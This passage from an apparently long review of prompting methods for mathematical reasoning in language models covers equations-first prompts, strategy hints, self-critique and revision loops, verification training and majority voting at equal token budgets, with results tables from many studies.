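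A better test of the equations themselves asks for written steps in both prompts and for equations first in only one. Of 1,916 problems, GPT-5 solved 168 only when asked for equations first and 144 only when not. If the equations made no difference, a gap that large would still occur almost one time in five. Across all five models and more than 9,000 paired results on competition problems, the gain from asking for equations first was 1.58 points, which is too consistent to be chance.

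Offering a choice of solving methods seems to add little. Nitarach and colleagues tested versions that asked for equations and then prescribed direct solving, written steps or code. Across three models and four tests, direct solving was best or tied for best in 9 of 12 cases. An earlier prompt from 2024, which asks for equations and then always has the model solve them by algebra, scored the same 64.0% on FinanceMath with GPT-5.

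Asking for equations can greatly lower scores when a problem has none. When sorting words alphabetically, GPT-5 scored 96.0% with a step-by-step prompt and 46.8% with Formula-One. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 98.4% to 56.0%. The models often took the instruction literally and tried to express the sorting as equations.

### Strategies that a model can carry out

A correct, relevant hint can still fail to help a model. Liang and colleagues studied this in February 2026 with solution strategies, such as splitting a problem into cases or factoring a number into primes. They distinguish a strategy's usage, or how often it appears in successful solutions, from its executability, or how well a particular model does when given it as a hint.

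Human solutions tend to state a strategy briefly and omit steps an experienced reader can fill in. For example, the hint "add a line that creates similar triangles" leaves the model to find the line, which may be the hardest part of the problem. The hint "place the triangle on coordinate axes and write an equation for each condition" leads to a longer calculation, but each step is routine. A model that is good at algebra and poor at spotting the right line may succeed only with the second hint.

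Liang and colleagues collected 4,895 competition problems, each with a human solution and a model's solution. A language model extracted three to five strategies from each solution, and a set of rules sorted them into 30 types. Human solutions relied more on symmetry, extra lines drawn in a figure, and invariants (quantities that stay the same as other parts of a problem change), while model solutions favored coordinates and algebra. The difference was largest in geometry.

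Liang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 each problem with a single strategy as a hint and checked the final answer. Hints about coordinates or case analysis often worked better when they came from model solutions. Hints about similar triangles or prime factors worked better when they came from human solutions, although models use those strategies less often. Liang and colleagues think that human hints help most when the right reformulation makes a problem much shorter, and that model hints help most when a solution needs many explicit steps.

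The formal measure is a probability:

U(s | x; m, π) = P(correct answer | x, s, m, π)

Here x is the problem, s the strategy, m the model, and π the prompt and sampling settings. The researchers estimate it from T attempts as

(1 + number of correct answers) / (2 + T)

They normally used three attempts. The estimate is then 4/5 if all three answers are correct and 1/5 if none are, so it never reaches 0 or 1. One stage of their training counts a strategy as a failure only if its estimate is 0.1 or lower. That can't happen with three attempts, so the published settings cannot all be right.

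The measure also doesn't subtract the model's success rate without a hint, so even a useless hint gets a high score on an easy problem. This doesn't affect the ranking of hints for a single problem, but it can distort comparisons between types of strategy if some types occur mostly on easier problems.

The resulting system chooses hints for each new problem. It collects strategies that worked on similar problems or belong to a fitting category, predicts how likely each is to lead to a correct answer, and puts up to five of them in the prompt. The table shows its effect on Qwen3-14B, averaged over five runs. Apex is a set of very hard competition problems.

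| Test | No hints | Hints from human solutions | Hints from model solutions | Selected hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out competition problems | 67.4% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 72.7% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| Apex | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12.7% | 14.7% |

The selected hints were best on every test, but the differences are small in absolute terms. On AIME 2025, a four-point gain is six more correct answers in 150 attempts. Qwen3-8B gained more, from 67.3% to 74.0%. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini gained about 4 to 13 points on AIME 2025.

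The hints also shortened the replies. Qwen3-14B wrote about 14,100 tokens per problem with selected hints and 16,300 without them. A search method that explores several partial solutions did better on Apex, at 15.9%, but used about 35,700 tokens.

Stronger models have less trouble with hints, but they still have some. Liang and colleagues put how often strategies occur and how well they work as hints on a common scale, then calculated the average distance between the two. It was 0.238 for the small DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.205 for Qwen3-14B and 0.173 for GPT-5.1.

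### Telling good strategies from bad ones

In *From Outcomes to Strategies*, Zhang, An and colleagues (September 2026) used many more attempts to rate strategies. They define a strategy's utility as the probability that a particular model reaches a correct answer with it, which is essentially Liang and colleagues' measure. They first trained models to write a short plan before the detailed solution.

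One of their examples is a car trip with four stretches at 40, 50, 60 and 48 km/h. The plan is to convert all times to hours, add up the distances and the times, and divide the total distance by the total time. This gives 102 km in 2 hours, or 51 km/h. A plan to average the four speeds would give 49.5 km/h.

For each of 32,000 problems, Qwen3-4B wrote eight plans and made 24 attempts with each. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair of plans only if there was at least a 90% probability that one was really better than the other. A pair with 18 and 12 correct answers would meet this threshold, at about 96%, but a pair with 15 and 12 would not, at about 80%.

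This left 53,464 pairs. A larger model then read each problem and its two plans, without seeing the results, and judged whether the preference was reasonable. It rejected about 5,000 pairs. Some were probably chance results that passed the first filter. Others may have involved plans that suit the model for reasons a reader can't see, the kind of mismatch Liang and colleagues found.

The larger model also wrote plausible but deliberately flawed plans, which used the wrong theorem, put the steps in an unworkable order, left out an essential step, pursued a misleading quantity, or were too vague to follow. Zhang and colleagues used all of these pairs to train a scoring model that takes only the problem and the plan as input.

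To test it, they had a trained version of Qwen3-4B write 20 plans for each of 600 problems and make one attempt with each plan. They then sorted each problem's plans by score.

| Plans, ranked by score | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Top fifth | 80.9% |
| Second fifth | 78.8% |
| Third fifth | 78.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 77.6% |
| Bottom fifth | 77.1% |

The ranking is in the right order, but the gap between top and bottom is only 3.7 points. A better scorer might produce a larger gap. Even so, on most of these problems the model seems to get the same result with almost any plan it would write itself.

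The scores also partly predict which plans work for other models. Zhang and colleagues gave the same plans to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and each model's accuracy was 3.0 to 3.5 points higher with the highest-rated plan than with the lowest-rated one. When two plans differed in measured success, the scoring model picked the better one 68.1% of the time for Qwen3-4B, whose attempts had supplied the scoring model's training data, and about 65% of the time for the other two, compared with 50% by chance. A plan's quality therefore depends partly on the mathematics and partly on the model that uses it.

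Training a model to plan first can help more than choosing among its plans. Qwen3-4B averaged 58.4% on four tests after training on solutions that began with a plan, compared with 53.9% after training on ordinary step-by-step solutions of matched length. Qwen3-8B showed a similar difference, but Llama 3.2 3B showed almost none. Using the strategy score as a reward during reinforcement learning added another two to three points compared with the same training without it.

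### New knowledge or better use of old knowledge

A study could test directly whether a conceptual prompt adds knowledge by supplying a result the model could not have learned in training, then checking whether the model can solve problems that depend on it. None of these studies does that, but their error analyses show what the models were missing.

When PaLM-2L failed on physics questions with step-back prompting, more than 90% of the errors came after it had stated the principles. Most were mistakes in reasoning or arithmetic. Nitarach and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had three other models classify 86 of Formula-One's failures. In 73.3% of them, the equation was right and the error came later. The three models agreed only moderately, so this figure is approximate.

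In most of these failures, the model had already written down the principle that a prompt would have supplied. The other quarter of the Formula-One failures began with a wrong equation, and supplying the correct one might have helped. Models rarely notice such mistakes on their own. When Nitarach and colleagues added an instruction to check the equations, GPT-5 revised none of them on the 200 finance problems, and its score rose by one problem.

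Adding concepts during training can work better than adding them to the prompt. In *Atomic Thinking of LLMs*, Kuang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training a small model only to complete mathematical definitions improved its other mathematical abilities.

Some gains from conceptual prompts may not depend on the relevant concept. *Relevant or Random* (2024) changed the analogical prompt so that the model wrote random examples instead of related ones. On some tasks this worked as well or better, and on GSM8K random biology examples gave a 4% boost. The main factor was whether the examples were correct. This makes it doubtful that analogical prompting works by reminding a model of similar problems, since writing out a few correct solutions of any kind may be enough.

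The choice of hints matters, however. When Liang and colleagues selected hints by how closely their wording matched the problem, Qwen3-8B scored 67.3% on AIME 2025, the same as without hints. With hints selected by their record of success, it scored 74.0%. Both sets of hints came from the same kind of solved problems and mostly describe standard techniques that a model at this level should know. The successful hints seem to have pointed the model to a technique that was likely to work.

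A few hints came close to giving away the answer. In one example from Liang and colleagues, an olympiad problem defines f(n) as the number of ways to write n as an ordered sum of powers of 2 and asks for the smallest n above 2013 for which f(n) is odd. The hints included the fact that f(n) is often odd when n = 2^k − 1. The next such number is 2047, which is the answer. The researchers removed only exact duplicates from their collection, so this hint might have come from a reworded version of the same problem. If that happened often, part of the measured gain comes from hints that give away the solution.

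## Asking a model to review its own answer

GPT-5 revised nothing when Nitarach and colleagues told it to check its equations. Models from 2023, by contrast, changed many answers when a prompt asked them to look for problems in their solutions, and they usually turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. A final score shows only the net result, so it helps to count separately the wrong answers that a review corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong.

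### The critique-and-revise loop

Self-review usually takes three prompts. The first asks for a solution. The second asks the model to criticise it, for example with "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The third asks for an improved answer based on the critique. The last two steps can repeat, and each round adds two model calls.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this loop on GSM8K. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She invites 16 friends and the bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first took off the quarter twice, which gave 9 bags and $18. After critiquing its answer, it correctly gave 12 bags and $24.

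In another problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, yogurts are sold in packs of four for $5, and the model must find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. In its critique, it calculated that a pack lasts two days, so yogurt costs $2.50 a day. It then multiplied this daily cost by the 15 two-day periods in the month instead of by 30 days, and changed its answer to $37.50.

The prompt may cause some of this damage, since an instruction to find problems implies that there are some. In a third example, GPT-3.5's first answer was right, but its critique opened with an apology for a mistake, repeated the same sums, and ended by reporting no problems.

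### Accuracy before and after review in 2023

The table gives GSM8K scores from Huang and colleagues. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test problems, and the other models answered a random sample of 200. For the last column, a program checked each answer against the answer key and sent only the wrong ones for review.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Review of wrong answers only |
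|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

After reviewing its answers twice, GPT-3.5 had changed about a quarter of them, or some 330, and had 16 fewer right than before. Some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. GPT-4 went from 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones to 178 right, so it must have changed at least 13 right answers to wrong ones.

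GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 received a more neutral prompt, which told them to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Two other neutral wordings gave similar results. With each of the three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo ended with one to three fewer correct answers than it started with, which could be chance, and Llama 2 lost at least 20 points.

Because the answer key limits review to wrong answers, right answers are never changed and the score can't fall. The critique prompt's claim that the answer contains a problem is also always true. Real users have no answer key. With only wrong answers retried, the score would probably rise even if the model ignored its critique and simply tried again.

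With the answer key, GPT-3.5 repaired about 111 of its 318 wrong answers, so it could often fix a mistake once something else had identified the answer as wrong. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding and correcting mistakes separately. The models were poor at finding logical mistakes, even in quite clear-cut cases, but could correct a mistake when told where it was.

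### When a review raises accuracy

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right. When it reviews them, it corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 77%. This happens even though the model corrects 25% of the wrong answers and spoils only 10% of the right ones, because there are four times as many right answers.

In general, if A is the accuracy before the review, r the share of wrong answers it repairs and s the share of right answers it spoils, the accuracy afterwards is

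A′ = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)r

This is higher than A only when

r / s > A / (1 − A)

At 80% accuracy, a review raises accuracy only if its repair rate (the share of wrong answers it corrects) is more than four times its spoil rate (the share of right answers it makes wrong). For GPT-4 on GSM8K, with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the spoil rate. The review in the example, which repairs 25% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, would help a weaker model. If only 60 of the 100 answers were right at the start, it would repair 10 and spoil 6, and accuracy would rise to 64%. A review with repair rate r and spoil rate s raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below r / (r + s), which is about 71% in this example.

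### Why re-deriving an answer tends to confirm it

A model has to reject a wrong answer before it can repair it, and many reviews fail at this point. The most natural check is to solve the problem again, but the model often repeats its mistake. In the tank problem, a model that misread the draining and reached 115 litres will probably reach 115 again.

In a check by contradiction, the model assumes its answer is right and looks for a conflict with the question. If the tank ends with 115 litres, it held 80 before the last 35 went in. That means 160 of the 240 litres drained away, which is two thirds rather than the one third given in the question. Like the backward check with a hidden number, this check uses different steps from the original solution.

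Qian, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SVSR*, compared deriving the answer again with checking it by contradiction on problems with images, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Qwen2.5 series. Deriving the answer again gave more accurate verdicts overall but was strongly biased towards approval, while checking by contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. Qian, Su and colleagues suggest that the first solution, which is still in the text, steers a new derivation towards the same result.

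They give no figures for this comparison, but *S²R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports them for a very similar one on 500 MATH problems. It compares checking an answer by solving the problem again with examining the answer without re-solving.

| Model | Check | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Re-solving | 87.3% | 67.0% | 80.1% |
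| Llama 3.1 8B | Without re-solving | 77.3% | 78.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | Re-solving | 90.2% | 67.4% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | Without re-solving | 76.2% | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Re-solving | 91.2% | 56.7% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Without re-solving | 82.8% | 68.0% | 61.6% |

The two middle columns cover only the first check in each reply. The last column probably includes later checks too. If it covered only first checks, it would be an average of the middle two columns and lie between them, but for checks without re-solving it falls outside that range.

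Whether a balanced check is better than re-solving depends partly on how many of the original answers are right. At Llama's rates, if 80 of 100 answers are right, re-solving would reject 10 right answers and 13 wrong ones, while the balanced check would reject 18 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The balanced check finds three more mistakes but raises eight more false alarms. If only 50 of the answers were right, it would reject 39 wrong answers instead of 33, with 11 false alarms instead of 6, which might be worth it. A false alarm also does no harm if the model then arrives at the same answer again.

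### Review on newer models and harder problems

Results from 2025 vary a good deal with the version of the review loop. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions on about 100 problems from each set and averaged the results over a range of models. The version from which Huang and colleagues had adapted their prompts raised accuracy by 0.5 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 0.2 on MATH. Self-Refine, which also writes feedback and then revises, raised accuracy by 5.3 and 6.7 points, respectively. A version of Reflexion without the outside tools it normally uses lowered accuracy by 18.8 and 10.1 points.

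Self-Refine's gain on GSM8K is hard to attribute to the review, because a plain step-by-step prompt gained 5.5 points over the same baseline. The later prompts may just have led the models to write out work they had skipped the first time. Huang and colleagues had warned about this kind of comparison. An earlier study had reported a large gain from review in a writing task where the model had to use a long list of words, but only its feedback prompt made clear that every word had to appear. When Huang and colleagues put that requirement into the first prompt, the first answers beat the reviewed ones.

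Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest recent counts in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*. They tested four 2026 models (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.6 Luna) on 170 competition problems, with the models' built-in thinking switched off. Every method started from the same 680 first answers (287 right, 393 wrong) and could run for up to three rounds.

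| Method | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | | | 42.2% |
| Reflect and rewrite in one step | 34 | 9 | 45.9% |
| Review against a checklist the model wrote | 36 | 11 | 45.9% |
| Self-Refine | 68 | 13 | 50.3% |
| Stepwise check with Python | 152 | 5 | 63.8% |

All of these reviews helped on average. Review raises accuracy only when it repairs more answers than it spoils, which explains part of the contrast with 2023. Here, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, so even equal repair and spoil rates would have raised accuracy. Self-Refine repaired 17.3% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4.5% of the right ones. At those rates, review would stop raising accuracy at a starting accuracy of about 79%, well below GPT-4's on GSM8K.

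But the rates also change with difficulty. On the 30 problems that all four models solved at the first attempt, Self-Refine turned no correct answers into wrong ones. GPT-4 had earlier changed at least 13 of 191 correct answers to wrong ones on grade-school problems. The newer models therefore seem much less likely to abandon a correct answer to an easy problem, though differences in the prompts may explain part of the improvement.

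Self-Refine added 12.4 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 4.1 for Qwen3.6-35B, and the one-step rewrite lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 1.2. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Self-Refine used about 36,000 tokens per problem, compared with 6,500 for the first answers. Because thinking was switched off, some of the benefit may come from the models doing reasoning during the review that they would normally do before answering.

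### Checking one claim at a time

Zou and colleagues propose the stepwise check in the last row of the table. The model turns its solution into an ordered list of claims and checks each in turn, running Python for calculations and searches. It stops at the first claim that fails, writes a diagnosis, and redoes the solution from that point. The check thus gives the model the location of the error, which Tyen and colleagues found was the information models lacked. Because the method uses Python, its results don't measure what a model can do by rereading its own text.

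The claims to check also include whether the answer is complete. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't show that −2 is missing. A model that only tests its proposed answer can therefore accept an incomplete one.

Even this method approved many wrong answers. About half of the 680 first answers passed its first check, and a quarter of those were wrong. One problem was to find every possible remainder when the whole-number part of n!/((n+1)(n+2)) is divided by 32. Qwen3.6-35B first listed seven values. The checker tried n = 1 to 50, found four more and added them. In the next round it searched the same range, found the same eleven values and approved the answer. The next case, n = 51, gives 28, which was not on the list, and four other values were also missing. The code was correct, but both checks assumed that searching up to n = 50 was enough.

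On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the stepwise check used about 89,000 tokens per problem. With a limit of 40,000 tokens after the first answer, Self-Refine did better, at 59.4% against 54.7% for the stepwise check. With a limit of 90,000, the stepwise check did better, at 65.9% against 61.8%.

### Reasoning models check themselves unasked

A reasoning model often reaches an answer in its thinking and then reviews the problem before replying. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much this review helps. They collected 3,427 solutions to competition problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and used another language model to mark every point where a candidate answer appeared.

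More than 90% of the re-checks left the answer unchanged. For most models, fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also re-checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, the opposite of what they should do to catch mistakes.

These figures cover only what happens after a first answer. If a model corrects a slip before reaching an answer, the study counts the problem as solved at the first try, so it probably understates the value of self-checking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence of such mid-solution corrections. When researchers planted errors in models' partly written solutions, every model except DeepSeek-R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy, but all of them recovered on some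 problems without any prompt to check. A planted error may be easier to spot than a model's own, which usually comes from a misreading that the model still holds.

Telling a model to verify its answer can add little if the model already re-checks most of its answers and nearly always approves them. The direct evidence is limited but consistent with this. Tie and colleagues found that added review left DeepSeek-V3 close to its baseline on most tasks, while QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, gained on most tasks but not on MATH. They class DeepSeek-V3 as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1's output, but it doesn't write long reasoning by default, so QwQ is the better test. Zou and colleagues switched thinking off, so their gains don't show whether the instruction helps models that think first. A proper test would give a leading 2026 model the same hard problems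 with and without the instruction, keep thinking on, and count the wrong answers it corrects and the right answers it spoils.

### Training a model to check

Asking a model to check its work doesn't improve its judgement of that work, but training can, at least in small models. In *S²R*, Ma and colleagues trained models to alternate between solving and checking until the answer passes a check. They started with 3,000 to 5,000 worked examples for each model and then used reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 48.0% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 51.2% to 64.8% for Qwen2 7B.

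Their most striking result is a rise from 51.0% to 84.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but that model had not been trained to follow instructions. Its developer's instruction-trained version scores 83.2%, so checking probably explains little of the rise.

Qian and colleagues measured repair and spoil rates on problems with images, before and after a similar course of training:

| Stage | Own errors detected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
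|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| After training on examples | 61.9% | 16.8% | 5.3% |
| After further training on preferred solutions | 69.2% | 23.1% | 2.9% |

If half of the first answers are right, reviewing them at these rates would add about 4.5 points before training and 10 after both stages. The examples alone would add less than 6, because they also made the model more likely to abandon right answers. A smaller study, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), likewise found that training on verification made small models much better at judging their own solutions and at recovering from corrupted reasoning.

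Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't have this effect. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, note that models trained this way often judge their own wrong solutions to be correct. Their remedy has the model write a solution and a verdict together and rewards both:

| | Verdict is correct | Verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Solution is wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

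This reward still favors approval. If the model's solution is right with probability p, approving it earns p on average, while rejecting it earns 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p). Rejection earns more only when p is below one third. A model that learned this rule perfectly would approve a solution it expected to be wrong three times out of five.

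## Comparing prompts when each may be sampled many times

Elaborate prompts usually take more tokens than simple ones. In tests by Zou and colleagues, Self-Refine on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used enough tokens to sample five plain solutions and take a vote. A fair comparison therefore gives every prompt the same token budget. The best prompt for one attempt also isn't always the best for twenty.

### Voting and its cost, 2022 to 2024

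Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They kept the eight worked examples from the original step-by-step experiments, but sampled 40 solutions per problem and took the most common final answer. PaLM 540B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

In one problem, a cyclist stops 20 miles into a 60-mile trip and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. PaLM's most probable solution left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct 25, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by computing 45 − 20. Voting works because correct solutions tend to agree on an answer, while wrong ones tend to give different answers.

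The number of samples can matter more than the prompt. With "Let's think step by step" and no examples, a single PaLM solution was right 43.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% with the eight examples. Voting over 40 solutions from the prompt without examples raised its accuracy to 69.2%, above that of a single solution with examples. When both prompts were sampled 40 times, the one with examples was still ahead, but only by about five points. Most of the gain from voting came from the first five or ten samples.

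By 2024 some researchers were reporting how much computation prompting strategies used, as well as their accuracy. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven strategies by the queries and tokens they used. Many of the strategies relied on the model to evaluate its own work, which models of the time mostly could not do.

Seßler, Rong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks*, ran seven methods on five sets of mathematics problems. They recorded dollars per problem for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and seconds per problem for two sizes of Llama 3. Voting over ten solutions cost the most and raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 93% to 95% on GSM8K and from 71% to 76% on MATH. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of method, and the method's effect on MATH accuracy was not statistically significant.

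However, their main score didn't compare prompts at equal budgets. It is the chance that at least one of three attempts is right. Each voting attempt is a vote over ten solutions, so voting got thirty solutions where a plain prompt got three. Some of the scores are also hard to believe. In their tests, GPT-3.5 solved 60% of GSM8K with one solution and 34% with voting, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 81.9% for voting with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

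### Eight prompts with equal budgets

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling*, compared eight strategies as the budget grew:

- the bare question, a free-form prompt that they call direct prompting
- "Let's think step by step"
- least-to-most prompting (sub-questions first)
- step-back prompting (principles first)
- analogical prompting (a related problem first)
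- Tree of Thoughts, in which the model explores several solutions and picks the most promising
- Self-Refine
- multi-agent debate, in which three copies of the model discuss their answers over several rounds

The six models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B, GLM-4-9B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Three of the six benchmarks tested mathematics: GSM8K, GSM-Hard (GSM8K with much larger numbers) and 500 MATH problems. The other three tested high-school biology, chemistry and physics.

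For the first five strategies, a budget of N meant N independent samples and a vote. For Self-Refine and debate it meant N rounds, and for Tree of Thoughts it meant N solution paths. Because some prompts cost more per sample than others, Liu and colleagues also compared the strategies at equal dollar cost, with output tokens priced at four times the rate of prompt tokens.

Some elaborate prompts led when the budget was small. As the budget grew, the one-line step-by-step prompt overtook them, and it ended with the highest average across the benchmarks on all six models. This was true whether the prompts were given equal numbers of samples or equal cost budgets. About 80% of the results on individual benchmarks followed the same pattern.

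The evidence is weaker for the three strategies that don't vote over independent samples. Liu and colleagues did not test them with very large budgets, because the text becomes long and expensive and earlier work had found no advantage over voting. They found that Self-Refine performed poorly even with several rounds.

### Why more samples can reverse the order

Suppose prompt A gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Prompt B gives the right answer 45% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 55%. The table shows how often a majority vote is right, with ties broken at random.

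| Samples | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 45.0% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 40.7% |
| 10 | 61.7% | 37.9% |
| 40 | about 90% | about 26% |

Prompt B is better with one sample, but prompt A is ahead with three, and every further sample widens the gap. With A, the right answer can win the vote even when most samples are wrong, because it is more common than any single wrong answer, whereas with B one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

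Liu and colleagues proved the general rule. Let p₁ be the probability that one sample gives the right answer, and let p₂, p₃ and so on be the probabilities of the wrong ones. They sort questions by difficulty for a particular prompt and model:

- A question is easy if p₁ is larger than every other probability. The chance that the vote is right never falls as samples are added, and it approaches 1.
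- A question is moderate if the right answer ties with others for first place. With k tied answers, the chance approaches 1/k.
- A question is hard if some wrong answer is more likely than the right one. The chance tends to fall, and it approaches 0.

The same question can be easy for one prompt and hard for another, as with A and B. Voting over many samples then makes the first prompt reliably right and the second reliably wrong.

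The ranking of two prompts can also reverse as the number of samples grows on a question that the model usually gets right with either prompt. On one GSM8K question, the step-back prompt gave the right answer with probability 0.64 and its main wrong answer with probability 0.35. The step-by-step prompt gave the right answer with probability 0.60 and two wrong answers with probability 0.20 each. Step-back was more accurate with one sample (64.0% to 60.0%) and with three (70.9% to 69.6%), but less accurate with five (75.7% to 76.9%).

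### How large the difference is

With unlimited votes, a prompt's accuracy would equal the share of questions that are easy for it, plus part of the few moderate ones. The table gives these limits for the four open-weight models over all six benchmarks.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | GLM-4-9B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 86.4% | 70.2% | 80.1% | 78.6% |
| Step by step | 88.2% | 71.3% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
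| Least-to-most | 87.6% | 71.0% | 82.1% | 80.5% |
| Step-back | 87.2% | 68.0% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| Analogical | 81.3% | 68.2% | 77.0% | 77.6% |

Step-by-step ranks first in every column, but never leads least-to-most by more than a point. On Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, the first four prompts are within half a point of one another. This is a strong argument against paying extra for an elaborate prompt, but much weaker evidence that the step-by-step sentence has a special advantage.

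The best prompt also varies on single mathematics benchmarks. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, it was least-to-most with one sample, step-by-step with three to ten, and step-back with 20 to 1,000. For GPT-4o-mini on MATH and Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, the question alone did best with many samples.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompt does well because it doesn't prescribe a route, so the model explores freely and its errors spread out. They measured how evenly each prompt's wrong answers were spread. Analogical prompting had by far the most clustered errors on all six models, which fits this explanation. The other prompts differed little, so error spread does less to explain their order.

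### Predicting the vote and avoiding bad ones

Running every prompt hundreds of times is expensive, so Liu and colleagues derived an estimate from a small sample. If p_max is the probability of the most common wrong answer and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

P(vote is right after N samples) ≈ Φ( (p₁ − p_max) · √N / √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p_max(1 − p_max)) )

With probabilities estimated from 40 samples per question, the formula predicted Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K to within 1% for ten or more votes, and it picked the best prompt at every budget tested. The formula treats the counts of the two answers as independent, although each vote for one answer is a vote the other can't receive, so it exaggerates how fast the vote settles on close questions. For prompt B with 40 samples, the formula gives 18%, while the true figure is about 26%. The error probably matters little on GSM8K,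 where most questions have a clear favorite.

The theorems also suggest two ways to improve voting. One is to sample only once on hard questions, since one sample at least has some chance of being right, and to vote on the rest. The other is to choose the best prompt for each question. With both changes and ten samples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 86.0% to 97.4% on GSM8K and from 15.2% to 61.0% on the 500 MATH problems.

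These gains are upper bounds, because an oracle supplied the difficulty labels and the best prompts. Deciding whether a wrong answer is more likely than the right one requires the answer key, which users don't have. Huang and colleagues also relied on the answer key when they reviewed only wrong answers. The 15.2% starting point also seems too low, since Xu and colleagues measured 32.8% for Llama 3 8B on 500 MATH problems with one step-by-step solution per problem.

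Without the oracle, most of the benefit disappeared. When Qwen2.5-7B had to choose its own prompt on GSM8K, it chose the step-by-step prompt for 99.7% of the questions. When it had to judge difficulty, it rated too many questions easy, and accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary voting. Its difficulty judgments helped somewhat on graduate-level science questions.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models on hard science questions, a vote over 64 samples was often less accurate than a single sample. Agreement among a few samples and the model's token-level uncertainty both take less compute to measure than a full vote, but neither showed which questions to vote on. The extra calls may be better used to test the candidate answers, as FOBAR does by hiding numbers in the question.

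### Reasoning models

Liu and colleagues did not test reasoning models. Voting has fewer errors to correct when single answers are already good. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that, as more answers are sampled from modern models, the gains level off early and sometimes reverse, while the computation required keeps growing.

Reasoning also changes how errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can run with or without a thinking section, so that the weights stayed the same. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. Althoubi then calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

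C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is how many of them give the answer a. In the example above, this probability is one third for prompt A and 1 for prompt B.

| Benchmark | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 0.141 | 0.263 |
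| AIME | Qwen3-32B | 0.096 | 0.193 |

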